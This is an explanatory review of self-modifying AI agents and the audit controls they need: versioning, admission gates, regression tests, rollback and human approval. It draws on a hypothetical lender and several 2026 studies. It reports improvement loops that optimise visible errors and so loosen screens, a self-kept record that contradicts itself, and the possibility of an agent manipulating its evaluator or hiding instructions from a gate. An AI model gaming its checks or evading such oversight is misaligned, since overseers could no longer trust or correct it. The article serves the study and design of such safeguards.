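# Self-modifying AI systems in high-stakes settings: architectures and audit requirements

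## What a self-modifying AI system is and what an audit asks of it

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to what determines its own later behaviour. Today it is usually an *agent* that runs on a large language model. An agent is software that takes a task, chooses its own next steps (such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message), looks at the results and continues. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions, add to their notes or alter the programs they call, which changes how they handle the next case. Much of the research aims at better scores on standard test sets, many of them programming tasks. When a bank or a hospital uses such a system, someone outside the team may also have to find out a year later which version made a particular decision and why that version was running.

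### What there is to modify

The *weights* of a language model are the many numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn input text into output text. A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay the same during use. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which usually combines standing instructions with the case at hand. *Tools* are programs the model can call, such as a lookup in a credit register, and *memory* is text that the system stores after one case and gives the model in a later one. The prompt, tools, memory, workflow and settings together make up the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

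The *policy* is harder to locate because no single file contains it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines it as a function that takes what the agent observes and returns a probability for each possible next action. Under this definition, the policy depends on both the weights and the context (prompt and memory), so a system can change what it does with a given applicant without altering any weights. The survey writes self-modification as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the whole system (its architecture, models, contexts and tools), τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it got, and Π′ is the system that faces the next task.

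### The loop, with an invented lender

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, distinguish an inner loop, in which the agent works through one task under a given harness, from an outer loop that changes the harness between tasks. The outer loop diagnoses failures, proposes edits, tests them and deploys those that pass. Neither loop changes the model's weights.

A hypothetical lender uses an agent to screen applications for small loans. The agent's instructions include the line "Turn down applicants who cannot supply three recent payslips." Over a month, forty rejected applicants complain.

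The system first collects the cases that went wrong and looks for what they have in common. Thirty-one of the forty complaints come from self-employed people, who have no payslips. Grouping matters because a single failure can be a random slip, and Shah and Kathrotia describe how systems that react to failures one at a time accumulate rules against problems that never existed. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts two failed runs in the same group only if they match on three points: what the checker finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and which general habit lay behind it. Two runs that both ran out of time, for example, may need different repairs.

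Next the system drafts candidate changes. In *Self-Harness*, the model that does the tasks also writes the candidates. The model has to keep each change small, and it attaches a note on the failure the change targets, the component it edits, its expected effect and what it might break. Suppose the lender's agent produces two candidates. Candidate A is "Do not turn anyone down for missing payslips." Candidate B is "If an applicant has no payslips, accept two years of tax returns instead."

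The system then runs both candidates on old applications, the thirty-one from the complaints and another four hundred that the agent had handled well. Candidate A settles all thirty-one complaints but lets through twenty-two people with no evidence of income, whom the old line had rightly stopped. Candidate B settles twenty-eight and introduces no new errors. A would have looked better on the complaints alone, since hardly anyone complains about a loan they should not have received. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit pipeline with the same lopsided feedback, and loops that relied only on visible errors often loosened the screen.

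The last step is to decide whether to keep or discard the candidate. Zhang and colleagues use two sets of tasks, one whose failures the proposing model has seen and one it never sees. They accept a candidate only if the number of passed tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. Accepted edits go into the next version of the harness, and rejected ones stay in a log. The lender's agent now runs with candidate B, and the next month's complaints start the loop again. Some systems that Shah and Kathrotia survey keep an archive of variants instead of a single new version, or use a router to pick a harness for each incoming task. With such a system, the lender's agent could handle two applications on the same morning under different instructions.

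Real edits are about as small as the invented one. For the model MiniMax M2.5, the starting harness had a line instructing the agent to inspect its workspace and find the smallest relevant place to edit. The system replaced that line with an instruction to work out which output file the task requires and create a first version of it early. After this edit and two others of similar size, the pass rate on 64 command-line tasks rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks.

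That is encouraging, but the second set is not fully independent. The acceptance rule used it in every round, so part of the gain there may come from selection. The benchmarks also come with a program that checks whether a result passes. A lender has no comparable check, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### What does not count

Ordinary retraining also changes a model's later behaviour, and it may use the same algorithms, but people choose the data and schedule the update. Gao and colleagues call a system self-evolving only if its updates draw on its own experience, the effect persists, and the system starts at least some of the learning itself. They treat this as a spectrum, with full autonomy more an aspiration than a description of existing systems. An auditor should probably read the definition broadly. It should still cover an agent that drafts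 a change for a person to accept with a click, because an audit needs to check how carefully the person reviews the change. It also makes little difference to an audit whether the agent edits its own harness or a second model does it. Shah and Kathrotia treat that as a design choice that depends mostly on how capable the first model is.

When an agent drafts a letter to an applicant, notices a wrong figure and corrects it, it changes only the letter. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of work within a single episode, in which the system carries the state of the piece from step to step and adjusts what it does next based on what it observes. The definition does not require the agent to behave differently in the next episode.

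Adaptation within one conversation is similar. If an applicant asks for shorter answers, the model gives them only until the conversation ends. But if the agent saves a note to memory that self-employed applicants tend to overstate their income, and the note appears in the prompt for the next applicant, one conversation has changed how the system treats other applicants. The note fully meets the definition of self-modification, even though nobody changed an instruction.

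### From proofs to tests

Programs that rewrite themselves under some form of control predate language-model agents. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that making the rewrite now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. The proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. Since "leaving the code alone" includes continuing to look for something better, a proved rewrite is also the best available one, relative to those axioms and the resources at hand. The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and one can construct environments in which it never proves any. *EvoUndo* (2026) traces a line from this design to recent agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and reports that these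 systems commonly validate their changes with benchmarks and regression tests. Passing such tests is a far easier condition to meet than proof, but it covers only the cases tested rather than everything the axioms describe.

### Five things an auditor needs

If a change is accepted because of tests that somebody chose and ran, an outsider who is to rely on the change has to be able to see those tests. Banks already have a discipline for this, model-risk governance, which covers the models they base decisions on. Akhtyamov summarises what it expects of a change as a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path, all of which presuppose a versioned object, so the record also has to name the version. The invented lender's entry could be short. Version 15 replaced version 14 on 3 March, after thirty-one complaints from self-employed applicants. On replay, it corrected twenty-eight of those cases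 and broke none of four hundred others. The head of credit policy approved it. Version 14 is in storage and can be restored within an hour.

Akhtyamov's complaint about continuous self-modification is that it dissolves the object under review, and one can watch this happen item by item.

Suppose the agent edits its instruction file in place, sometimes several times a day. If an applicant it refused on 3 March asks for the grounds in June, the file contains only the June text. A list of the dates on which versions changed may not help either. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic updated a research system whose agents were often in the middle of long jobs. Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic over gradually. During such a release, the time of a decision does not identify the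 version that made it, so the lender has to record the version's name with each decision. A file history also cannot capture every change if the lender rents its model, because the provider can change the model while the harness stays the same. Akhtyamov concedes that keeping the harness fixed does not prevent this.

The reason for a change can also be lost, though this is harder to notice. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any edit, so a justification is weak evidence that the edit had a cause. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) addresses this by attaching a prediction to each edit. The entry records the evidence of failure, the supposed root cause, the fix, and which tasks the edit should repair or might break. The next round compares the prediction with the results and confirms or reverts the edit. In the lender's case, the agent would have predicted thirty-one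 repairs and achieved twenty-eight, which suggests that it had misread the problem for three applicants. Because an auditor can check a prediction against results, it is much more useful than a written explanation alone.

Test results can go out of date when the system changes. The replay on 3 March tested version 15, which is no longer in use once version 16 is running. Ge and colleagues point out that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that people had already accepted, so the lender cannot assume the old result still holds. It must either repeat the full test after every edit or have an argument for why the edit could not have affected the rest of the system.

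Of the audit items, the approver seems to have the thinnest evidence. In a loop that runs overnight, code approves the change. *HarnessX* (2026) supports human approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, but its experiments never used the feature. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the record names the automatic gate as the deploying identity. Neither work shows how well people would judge such changes at the pace a loop proposes them.

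A self-modification can be reversed only if the builders kept the old version, which is not difficult when the part that changes is text. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) calls self-modification on conventional architectures invisible and irreversible. It proposes storing an agent's rules in the same event log as its actions, so that each self-change becomes an event one can replay or branch from. The paper argues from design and does not present a working self-improving agent. Its claim about conventional architectures also looks too sweeping, since *HarnessX* attaches a rollback target to every edit it ships.

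Akhtyamov goes further, concluding from that last point that an edit to the harness supplies the cause, test, approver and rollback path "by construction", while an update to the weights supplies none of them naturally. The contrast is fair for versions and rollback, since one can compare two instruction files line by line and restore the old one. But the comparison doesn't include a cause, test or approver. Those exist only if something outside the agent requires them before the change takes effect and records them.

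### When the stakes are high

How much of this apparatus is worth having depends on what a bad version can do before anyone notices. A setting is high-stakes if the harm can be severe, if nobody can undo it, or if the law obliges someone to explain the decision. An agent that adjusts drug doses can cause severe and often irreversible harm. An agent that opens valves in a chemical plant can do so within seconds, and restoring its previous version does not recover the chemicals it released.

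The loan example is less serious because a lender can usually reconsider a wrongful refusal. The decision is still regulated, since the EU's AI Act classes assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Akhtyamov gives 2 December 2027 as the date the corresponding obligations start to apply. If an applicant has a legal right to an explanation, the lender needs the exact instructions that were in force when the system made the decision. Without them, the lender cannot give a truthful explanation, even if the refusal was correct.

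High stakes also change what a test has to measure. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than their rule about pass rates. That rule counts every passed task equally, so a new version of a dosing agent that fixes three harmless formatting errors but introduces one fatal overdose would score two tasks higher than the old version.

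## Which parts of the system may change

The lender in the earlier example let its agent change one line of instructions. It could also have let the agent change its tools, the order of its steps, the notes it carries from one applicant to the next, and even the program that proposes the changes. The *mutable surface* is the set of components that a system has permission to change. The builders choose it before anyone tests a particular change, and a narrow surface makes every later test easier because fewer things can go wrong.

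Permission to change "the harness" is too vague, because sources define the term differently. *HarnessX* divides the harness into nine parts, including how outcomes are judged, the rules that keep the agent from looping or overspending, logging, and which model does which job. It reports edits to all nine. Under that definition, an agent that may edit its harness may also edit its own safety rules and logs. Akhtyamov uses the term more narrowly, for instruction text, tool-call logic and the way named units of behaviour fit together.

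*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) specifies which parts of a robot's system may change. Between missions, four things may change: the rules that select what information the model sees, the task templates, the preferences among the robot's skills, and the limited recovery steps it takes after a failure. The model's weights, the acceptance test for changes, the component that records a step as done, and the safety interlocks may not change. In the paper's trials, a four-legged robot inspected a warehouse and walked a circuit under this design, but the trials did not test the procedure for revising the changeable parts.

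### Nine surfaces, from easy to hard

An auditor will want to know whether a change shows up as a readable difference between two texts, whether someone can test it without running the whole system, and whether restoring the old version undoes it. From the easiest surface to review to the hardest, the answers are roughly these:

| Surface | Readable as a text difference? | Testable alone? | Reversible? |
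|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and thresholds | Yes, often a single number | Largely, by replaying old cases at the new value | Yes |
| Instruction text | Yes, though its effect may not be | No, only with the model running | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Yes | The tool's code, yes; the model's use of it, no | Yes, except for what the tool has already done |
| Workflow | Yes | Single steps only | Yes, but cases in progress need care |
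| The agent's code | Yes, for a programmer | In part | Yes |
| Stored memories | One note, yes; thousands, hardly | No, because notes act in combination | Only if the store keeps old entries and their origins |
| Model weights | No | No, only as a whole release | Yes, if someone kept a copy |
| The improvement procedure | Yes, as code | Only by letting it produce many changes | The procedure, yes; the changes it made, no |
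| The evaluator | Usually | Only against judgements from outside the system | The evaluator, yes; the changes it let through, no |

Memory ranks lower than instructions, although both are plain text, because the agent writes notes while it works and a note matters only in later cases where the system retrieves it. Deleting a bad note also does not remove conclusions the agent drew from it and stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by never overwriting records. Each new record identifies the older one it replaces, and long-term records include their source and period of validity, so someone can at least trace where the information came from.

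The last two rows, the improvement procedure and the evaluator, rank below weights even though a person can usually read them. A new release of the weights changes behaviour once, and a team can test the result. A new improvement procedure affects every later change. A new evaluator changes what test results mean, including any that would have shown the new evaluator was a mistake.

A surface can also be open to change in only one direction. In the robot's design, a planner may add a safety restriction but may not remove one that a lower layer imposes. The lender could let its agent ask for more documents on its own but require a person's approval before it asks for fewer. An agent that keeps adding requirements will still turn away people who should get a loan, but those people can complain.

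### The argument for changing only the harness

Akhtyamov argues that in regulated lending only the harness should evolve, because supervisors review versioned objects, and because harness edits, unlike weight updates, can be split into changes that people can name.

The premise about supervisors describes their practice well enough. In the US, however, guidance on bank models has excluded agentic AI since April 2026, so for agents the practice is more a habit than a rule. The premise also proves less than it seems to, because a versioned object can be as large as a complete model with all its weights.

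Akhtyamov's premise about weights is half right. Subtracting one release of a language model from the next gives billions of small differences, none of which represents a behavior such as "accepts tax returns". But Akhtyamov also calls weight updates continuous, which describes a model that learns after every case better than one that a team trains for a month, freezes, numbers and validates before release. Akhtyamov's design identifies the fixed model by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the same method would work for a retrained model.

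A bank cannot undo just part of a change to a model's weights. If a new release reads tax returns better but refuses more self-employed applicants, the bank has to accept or reject the whole release. Each release also needs a full validation, which is practical once a quarter but not every night.

*HarnessX* illustrates how a failure becomes harder to trace when the model's weights and the harness change together. In one of its modes, each round trains the model and edits the harness from the same stored runs, and neither update takes account of the other. The reported gain over changing the harness alone is 4.7%. If the agent then fails at something it used to do well, either update could be responsible. The team could find out which by testing the old weights with the new harness and the new weights with the old harness, but this would require extra test runs in every round.

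The premise about harness edits looks the safest of the three, and I think it is where the argument needs the most repair.

Akhtyamov's harness consists of *primitives*, named units of behaviour that a team can test one at a time, such as a check on who owns a company. In the simulation behind the argument, a screen raises a flag when an alert is of a listed type and an owner's stake reaches a threshold. An edit could add or remove one of five alert types, move the threshold in steps of five percentage points, or replace the ownership check with the other one in a library of two. This allows about 1,300 possible settings (32 sets of alert types, 21 thresholds and two checks), few enough for a reviewer to have tested them all in advance. The harness text never exceeded 253 characters.

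Nobody can draw up such a list for free text. A language model that may write any sentence into its instructions can keep adding sentences, and an instruction file with four hundred special cases is hard to understand as a whole, even if a person can read each one. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the length and number of rules would then need limits, and that free-text edits can break more. The simulation did not use a language model, so it did not test whether free-text edits stay reviewable.

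Even a short edit can have an effect that its wording does not reveal. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. Version 64 of one agent was right 61% of the time. Two versions later, after a change to the prompt, the agent accepted 94% of the papers and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The system blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair". That diagnosis is a guess by the same system that wrote the phrases, but a reviewer who saw "critical yet fair" in a list of edits would probably have approved it. *HarnessX* gives a general reason for such surprises, which is that edits to shared parts spread through context, tools, memory and control rules. Its automatic type checks show that a new part fits into the harness, but not how the agent will behave with it.

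Akhtyamov acknowledges that the restriction also limits the system to learning what instructions and combinations of primitives can express. One simulated rule change replaced an owner's direct stake with the stake calculated along a chain of companies, a rule that no threshold on the direct stake can reproduce. The repair was possible only because the library already contained the right check. In a real bank, an engineer would have had to write it. *HarnessX* describes a similar limit for small models, a "scaffolding ceiling" beyond which no edit to the harness supplies reasoning ability that the model lacks.

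A bank that freezes the model's weights gives up some improvement, but the limit on what it can gain by changing the harness alone may be fairly high. Across 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark, such changes raised scores by an average of 14.5 percentage points. On one benchmark, the weakest model gained 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2.

A narrower rule than Akhtyamov's still holds. An automatic loop should change only what someone can bound in advance, and people should release new weights as whole, validated versions. Whether the changing part belongs to the harness matters less than whether it has limits. This rule excludes an instruction file that can grow forever, even though the file belongs to the harness. A small scoring formula with three coefficients, each confined to a range, is allowed, although its coefficients are weights in the ordinary statistical sense.

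### Hyperagents

So far the part that proposes changes has stayed the same from round to round, but Zhang and colleagues make it editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent. Its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rewrote its own code, but its instructions on what to improve came from a fixed step written by people. The hyperagent starts with a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of its code.

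In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, the parent writes a modified copy of itself, and a fixed evaluator scores the copy. The chance of picking a given parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the parent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working copies the parent has already produced. The formula favours high scorers with few descendants. Any copy that runs enters the archive, however badly it scores, so the archive does not work as an admission gate.

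The experiments ran each method five times. On paper review, median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.710 (95% interval 0.590 to 0.750). The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent could not produce answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning to do so. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the same search reached only 0 on paper review and 0.213 on reward design.

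The main result is that the system improved its way of making improvements, and that this improvement carried over to another subject. The researchers took hyperagents from these runs and tested them on grading olympiad-level mathematics solutions. They held the meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0, and the evolved ones achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100.

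It is less clear how much that helps. When the meta agent could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had adapted the fixed step to each subject. That version scored 0.590 and 0.348 on the first two tasks, and its shortfall was not statistically significant either. A lender that makes one kind of decision and has its own engineers might lose very little performance by using a fixed procedure.

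Keeping the improvement procedure fixed would make the system much easier to audit. An auditor could examine once what evidence the procedure reads and what kinds of edit it may propose, whereas a hyperagent's procedure has to be examined again whenever a new version rewrites it. To explain why version 66 of a hyperagent contains a certain rule, an auditor has to read the meta agent that wrote it, then the earlier one that wrote that meta agent, and so on back to the start. Testing the procedure is also slow, since a single measurement of the kind described above takes 50 rounds. Restoring an old meta agent doesn't change the task agents that its successor has already produced.

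The hyperagents also built their own memory and performance tracker, unprompted. The component under review therefore wrote records that an auditor might want to rely on. According to one stored note, version 64 accepted 53% of the papers, but according to a later summary by the same system, it rejected 53%. Both cannot be true of the same set of papers, and the accuracy figures fit the first. Later versions used such notes to decide what to change.

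Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model and the number of rounds outside the editable program, ran everything in a sandbox and published the logs. In one further experiment, they also made the choice of parents editable. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten formula, and none of these differences was significant. The evidence is weak, but it gives a regulated firm no reason to make the choice of parents editable.

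### Three borderline cases

Suppose the lender's agent stores a note that reads "Returns from this accountant are always in order, so skip the tax-office check." Although the note is stored as a memory, it removes a step from the workflow, so the lender should require the same approval as for removing a check. Searching notes for the word "skip" won't be enough, because "this accountant has been reliable" could have the same effect. It is safer to run the check in code, where no note can switch it off. Wang and colleagues do something similar with the robot's verifier, which never receives records that come from the planner's own conclusions.

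Refreshing a document index changes the system, but it is not self-modification when people wrote and released the new content. If the lender's agent looks up lending policy in a searchable collection, and the policy department publishes a new edition overnight, the agent may decide differently in the morning. Akhtyamov lists this among the reasons why identical harnesses can behave differently. The lender should give each state of the index a version and store that version with every decision. If the agent's own case summaries go into the index, the index is a memory and refreshing it is self-modification.

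The last case is a threshold that adjusts itself by a fixed formula. Suppose the lender sends doubtful applications to a human reviewer, and every Monday a formula resets the threshold so that about 5% of applications go to review. This is the easiest kind of self-modification to approve in advance. The lender can approve the formula together with a minimum and maximum value, log each new value, and require separate approval for any change to the formula or the limits.

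The input to the formula needs as much attention as the limits. A cut-off that follows the volume of applications is fairly harmless, but one that follows visible errors has the same bias as the complaints that favoured the looser candidate A, and it can keep loosening the screen until the cut-off reaches its limit.

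## The test a change must pass before it is kept

Limiting what the system may change does not prevent bad changes within those limits. The lender's candidate A was a short edit to a file the agent was allowed to edit, and only replaying four hundred old applications exposed its twenty-two errors.

An *admission gate* is the procedure that decides whether to keep a candidate change, and it is separate from the agent that proposed the change. To pass, the candidate must show a measured improvement on the failure that prompted it and must not break more than a stated share of the cases that the current version handles correctly. A case that goes from right to wrong is a *regression*, and a past success that the gate reruns to check for regressions is a *protected case*. If the lender tolerates regressions on 1% of protected cases, candidate A fails with regressions on 5.5%, and candidate B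 passes with none.

### An admission rule in full

Akhtyamov gives a rule for the simulated credit screen, with a value for every constant. The screen flags some company owners and clears the rest, so it can raise a false alarm or miss an owner it should have flagged.

The gate runs the current version and the candidate on the same stored cases. Suppose that false alarms prompted the candidate. The gate then takes the n stored cases that deserve no flag and counts b, the cases where only the current version raises a false alarm, and c, the cases where only the candidate does. The paired gain is

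g = (b − c) / n

and its estimated variance is

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³.

Each case adds +1, −1 or 0 to the count, so v is the usual variance of an average (the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, all divided by n). The gate keeps the candidate only if

g − 1.96 √v > 0 and r / |C| ≤ 0.005,

where C is the set of all stored cases that the current version gets right, whether they deserve a flag or not, and r is the number of those that the candidate gets wrong. The first condition holds when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the gain is above zero. The second allows one broken case in two hundred.

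The tolerance is above zero because the simulated agent has a 2% chance of giving the opposite of the answer its rule produces. Some of the current version's answers are therefore right only because a wrong rule's answer was reversed, and a repair that corrects the rule makes those answers wrong.

A candidate that the gate rejected shows how the two conditions work together. After the simulated supervisor changed how to calculate an owner's stake, the most frequent visible errors were false alarms about people with a formal designation, such as an entry on a sanctions list. The candidate made the screen ignore designations. Among 4,561 cases that deserved no flag, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a net gain of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9), so it passed the first condition. However, of the 6,696 stored cases that the current version handled correctly, the candidate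 would have gotten 864 (12.9%) wrong, because the screen would have cleared designated owners with large stakes. The tolerance allowed only 33 such errors, so the candidate failed the second condition.

After 21 such rejections, the system stopped adjusting the old check and began trying replacements from its library. The fifth replacement cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and broke 21 cases (0.31%), so the gate kept it.

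A candidate can pass both conditions and still make more errors overall. With the case numbers above, a candidate that removed four false alarms and added none would barely meet the first condition. It could also turn 33 correct flags into misses and still meet the second. The gate kept no such candidate in the simulation, but the formula allows it. A lender that fears misses more than false alarms should set a separate, lower tolerance for misses.

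### Visible false alarms and hidden misses

Akhtyamov tested the gate in 90 runs, with ten random seeds for each combination of three kinds of rule change and three severities. In every run the screen processed 23,000 alerts, and the rule changed after 70% of them in a way that made the old screen flag too many people. The gate kept 144 of 7,449 candidates. It rejected 5,640 for lack of a significant gain and 1,665 for regressions. None of the 144 increased errors on the half of the stored cases that the gate never used. At the low and middle severities, the screen ended up as accurate as one that had applied the new rule correctly from the start.

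In a second set of runs, the same loops kept any candidate change that produced fewer visible errors in the latest 500 cases. They kept 550 changes, and 309 of them increased the true number of errors. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final screen missed more than 10% of the people it should have flagged.

This happens because analysts review every flag but audit only 5% of the cases that the screen clears, so they find every false alarm but only about one miss in twenty. A change that removes ten false alarms and adds a hundred misses appears to remove ten errors and add five. The loop therefore kept changes that simply flagged fewer people. In one group of runs, where the supervisor had ruled that some types of alert no longer counted, the final screen missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate was 2.0%, the same as the correct screen's. When the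 rule change was a higher ownership threshold, flagging fewer people was the right repair, and the ungated loop did almost as well as the gated one.

Counting each audited miss twenty times would take less work, though the simulation did not include this correction. It would remove the bias on average, but a window of 500 cases contains at most 25 audited ones, so the estimate would vary widely. The gate avoids the problem because its stored cases have a correct answer for every owner, including those the screen cleared. A program can compute such answers for a rule about ownership stakes but not for loan repayment, so a gate for lending decisions would need another source of labels.

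The simulation used no language model, and its proposer picked edits at random from a list. The runs therefore show that the gate can pick good changes out of a mixed set, but not how good a language model's proposals would be. The result of zero harmful changes among 144 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The gate used the even-numbered cases of one stream and the audit used the odd-numbered ones, all labelled by the same rule, so an edit that passes on one half will nearly always pass on the other. Akhtyamov concedes that any gated version should be expected to score zero on this audit. The contrast with the ungated loop and the screen's accuracy on later cases, after the rule had changed, are better evidence.

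### When the gate blocks the right repair

Each stored case includes the answer that was correct when the case was stored. If the rule later changes, a correct repair gives different answers, and a gate that still uses the old ones counts the differences as errors. Akhtyamov ran the gate with the old answers, and it rejected all 8,490 candidates, 470 of which were the exactly correct repair.

The remedy is to relabel the stored cases before testing any change. Someone in compliance writes the new rule as a short program, which works out a new answer for each case from the facts on file. The system can then search for a repair by itself, although a person has decided what counts as correct. If that person encodes the rule wrongly, the test will pass changes that fit the mistake and reject those that do not. Relabelling also requires the right facts to be on record. A lender that begins to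 accept tax returns cannot relabel its old refusals if it never asked whether those applicants had any.

The tolerance can also block a correct repair. In the hardest version of the change to ownership stakes, 70% of cases involved a chain of several companies, so the correct check changed the answer in a large share of cases. The gate accepted the correct check in five of ten runs. In the other five, it rejected the check a total of 24 times, and the average false-alarm rate across all ten runs stayed at 18.1%.

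A rough calculation from the published figures explains why the chances were about even. The current version handled some 6,300 stored cases correctly, so the gate allowed about 31 regressions. The old check was wrong on about 1,700 harmless cases, but random error made about 34 of them come out right. The correct repair turned those 34 wrong. Chance put that number slightly above the limit in some runs and slightly below it in others, which determined whether the run succeeded.

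Doubling the tolerance to 1% rescued all ten runs. No harmful change got through at either setting, so the simulation doesn't show what risk the looser limit adds. Akhtyamov would prefer a limit that scales with the noise expected on the cases a candidate affects. Setting such a limit will be harder with a language model, because its random errors differ from one run to the next. The simulation avoided this problem by using the same random draw for both versions of the screen on each case.

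### Replaying rules that agents wrote

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on changes that language models proposed. After each turn, a separate evaluator scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. When the scores stall or fall and a closer check confirms a failure, the system stores the session and notifies the agent. The agent can then write itself a rule, such as to verify a file's location before any destructive action.

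To test the new rule, the system applies it while the agent replays up to three stored sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions. The evaluator then scores the results. The rule stays if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

The experiment had 16 pairs of runs, with and without the harness, across four models and four sets of tasks. Replay accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work, in one case lowering the task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, which were a third of the 631 rules that improved their target.

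The true share could be higher, because two protected sessions are a small sample. If a rule breaks one case in ten, the chance that two randomly chosen cases both survive is 81%. The protected sessions are also unrepresentative, because a session enters the store when something in it went wrong. The gate therefore protects whatever the agent still did well in a session that failed. On the other hand, some of the 211 may be false alarms, because agents vary from run to run. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

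The gate accepted 1,244 of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed. About two thirds of the accepted rules never went through replay and were instead accepted through a weaker *forward trial*. In this trial, the system puts the rule into use and accepts it if, over the next three sessions, the original failure stops or its rate drops by at least five percentage points. If there is no earlier record, the system assumes a previous failure rate of 100%, so a rule passes even when the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. The trial includes no protected cases and cannot detect damage elsewhere. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules.

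In a forward trial, an untested rule would decide the lender's next three applications. That may be acceptable if a person checks each decision before it goes out, but the same kind of trial would be hard to defend for a drug dose.

Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent is not working against the gate. The agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the stored sessions or the record of accepted rules. The design does not protect against an agent that finds another place to store instructions, manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule that does harm none of the measures detect.

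Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two differences were statistically significant. The comparison also does not isolate the gate's effect, because the agents without the harness could not modify themselves at all. Isolating it would require running agents that keep every rule they write, which Tayebati and colleagues did not do. The harness as a whole raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times slower.

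### Counting flips instead of averages

Software teams have long run their old tests again before each release, and Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, applies the habit to agents. In each round the pipeline produces one release candidate and runs it on all the development tasks. It then lists the tasks that flipped from pass to fail and those that flipped from fail to pass. There is no fixed threshold. The decision weighs the two lists and also considers whether the repairs fall on the problems that the candidate was supposed to address. On a benchmark of tool use, the pipeline accepted eight candidates and rejected three. Four of the eleven rounds show how it decided:

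| Round | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Share of passing tasks broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.7% | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | Rejected |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | Rejected |

A rule based only on the average would have accepted the round 3 candidate, which passed 14 more tasks than its predecessor. The round 11 candidate broke a smaller share of tasks than the one in round 2, but it repaired even fewer. Each decision is reasonable given the lists. But without a threshold set in advance, an auditor cannot check whether the same evidence would have led to the same decision a week later.

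Zhang also ran the pipeline without the gate, on tasks that involve using websites. Pass-to-fail flips rose from 18 to 95, and four releases broke more tasks than a preset limit allowed, compared with none with the gate. The final test score was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0% against 34.2%. Judging the gate by the count of bad releases is nearly circular, since the count measures the same thing that the gate restricts. A bigger concern is that the gate counted flips on the development tasks, which the pipeline had studied to design its repairs. The final gated version passed 78.5% of those tasks but only 34.2% of the test tasks, so a low number of regressions on familiar tasks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

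It is unclear whether a gate reduces performance. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on five benchmarks, changing only the gate and keeping the proposer and the budget the same. Its rule, which resembles Akhtyamov's, compares the versions before and after an edit on each case, requires the wins to outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain, and caps the share of solved cases that the edit may break. Compared with a gate that accepts any rise in the average, this rule lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs and left it unchanged in the other. The final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. One likely reason is that each accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next, so an edit that breaks things also makes later edits worse.

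*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets the regression limit at zero for agents that work with electronic health records. Its gate tests each candidate on up to 36 earlier cases, half of which the agent had failed. It first reruns the current version on the same cases, because some old successes will fail on a second attempt even without a change. The candidate must bring a net improvement and fail no more of the old successes than the current version does in the rerun. One open model's accuracy on a benchmark of health-record tasks rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the checks, the agent's self-written instructions were no better than having none.

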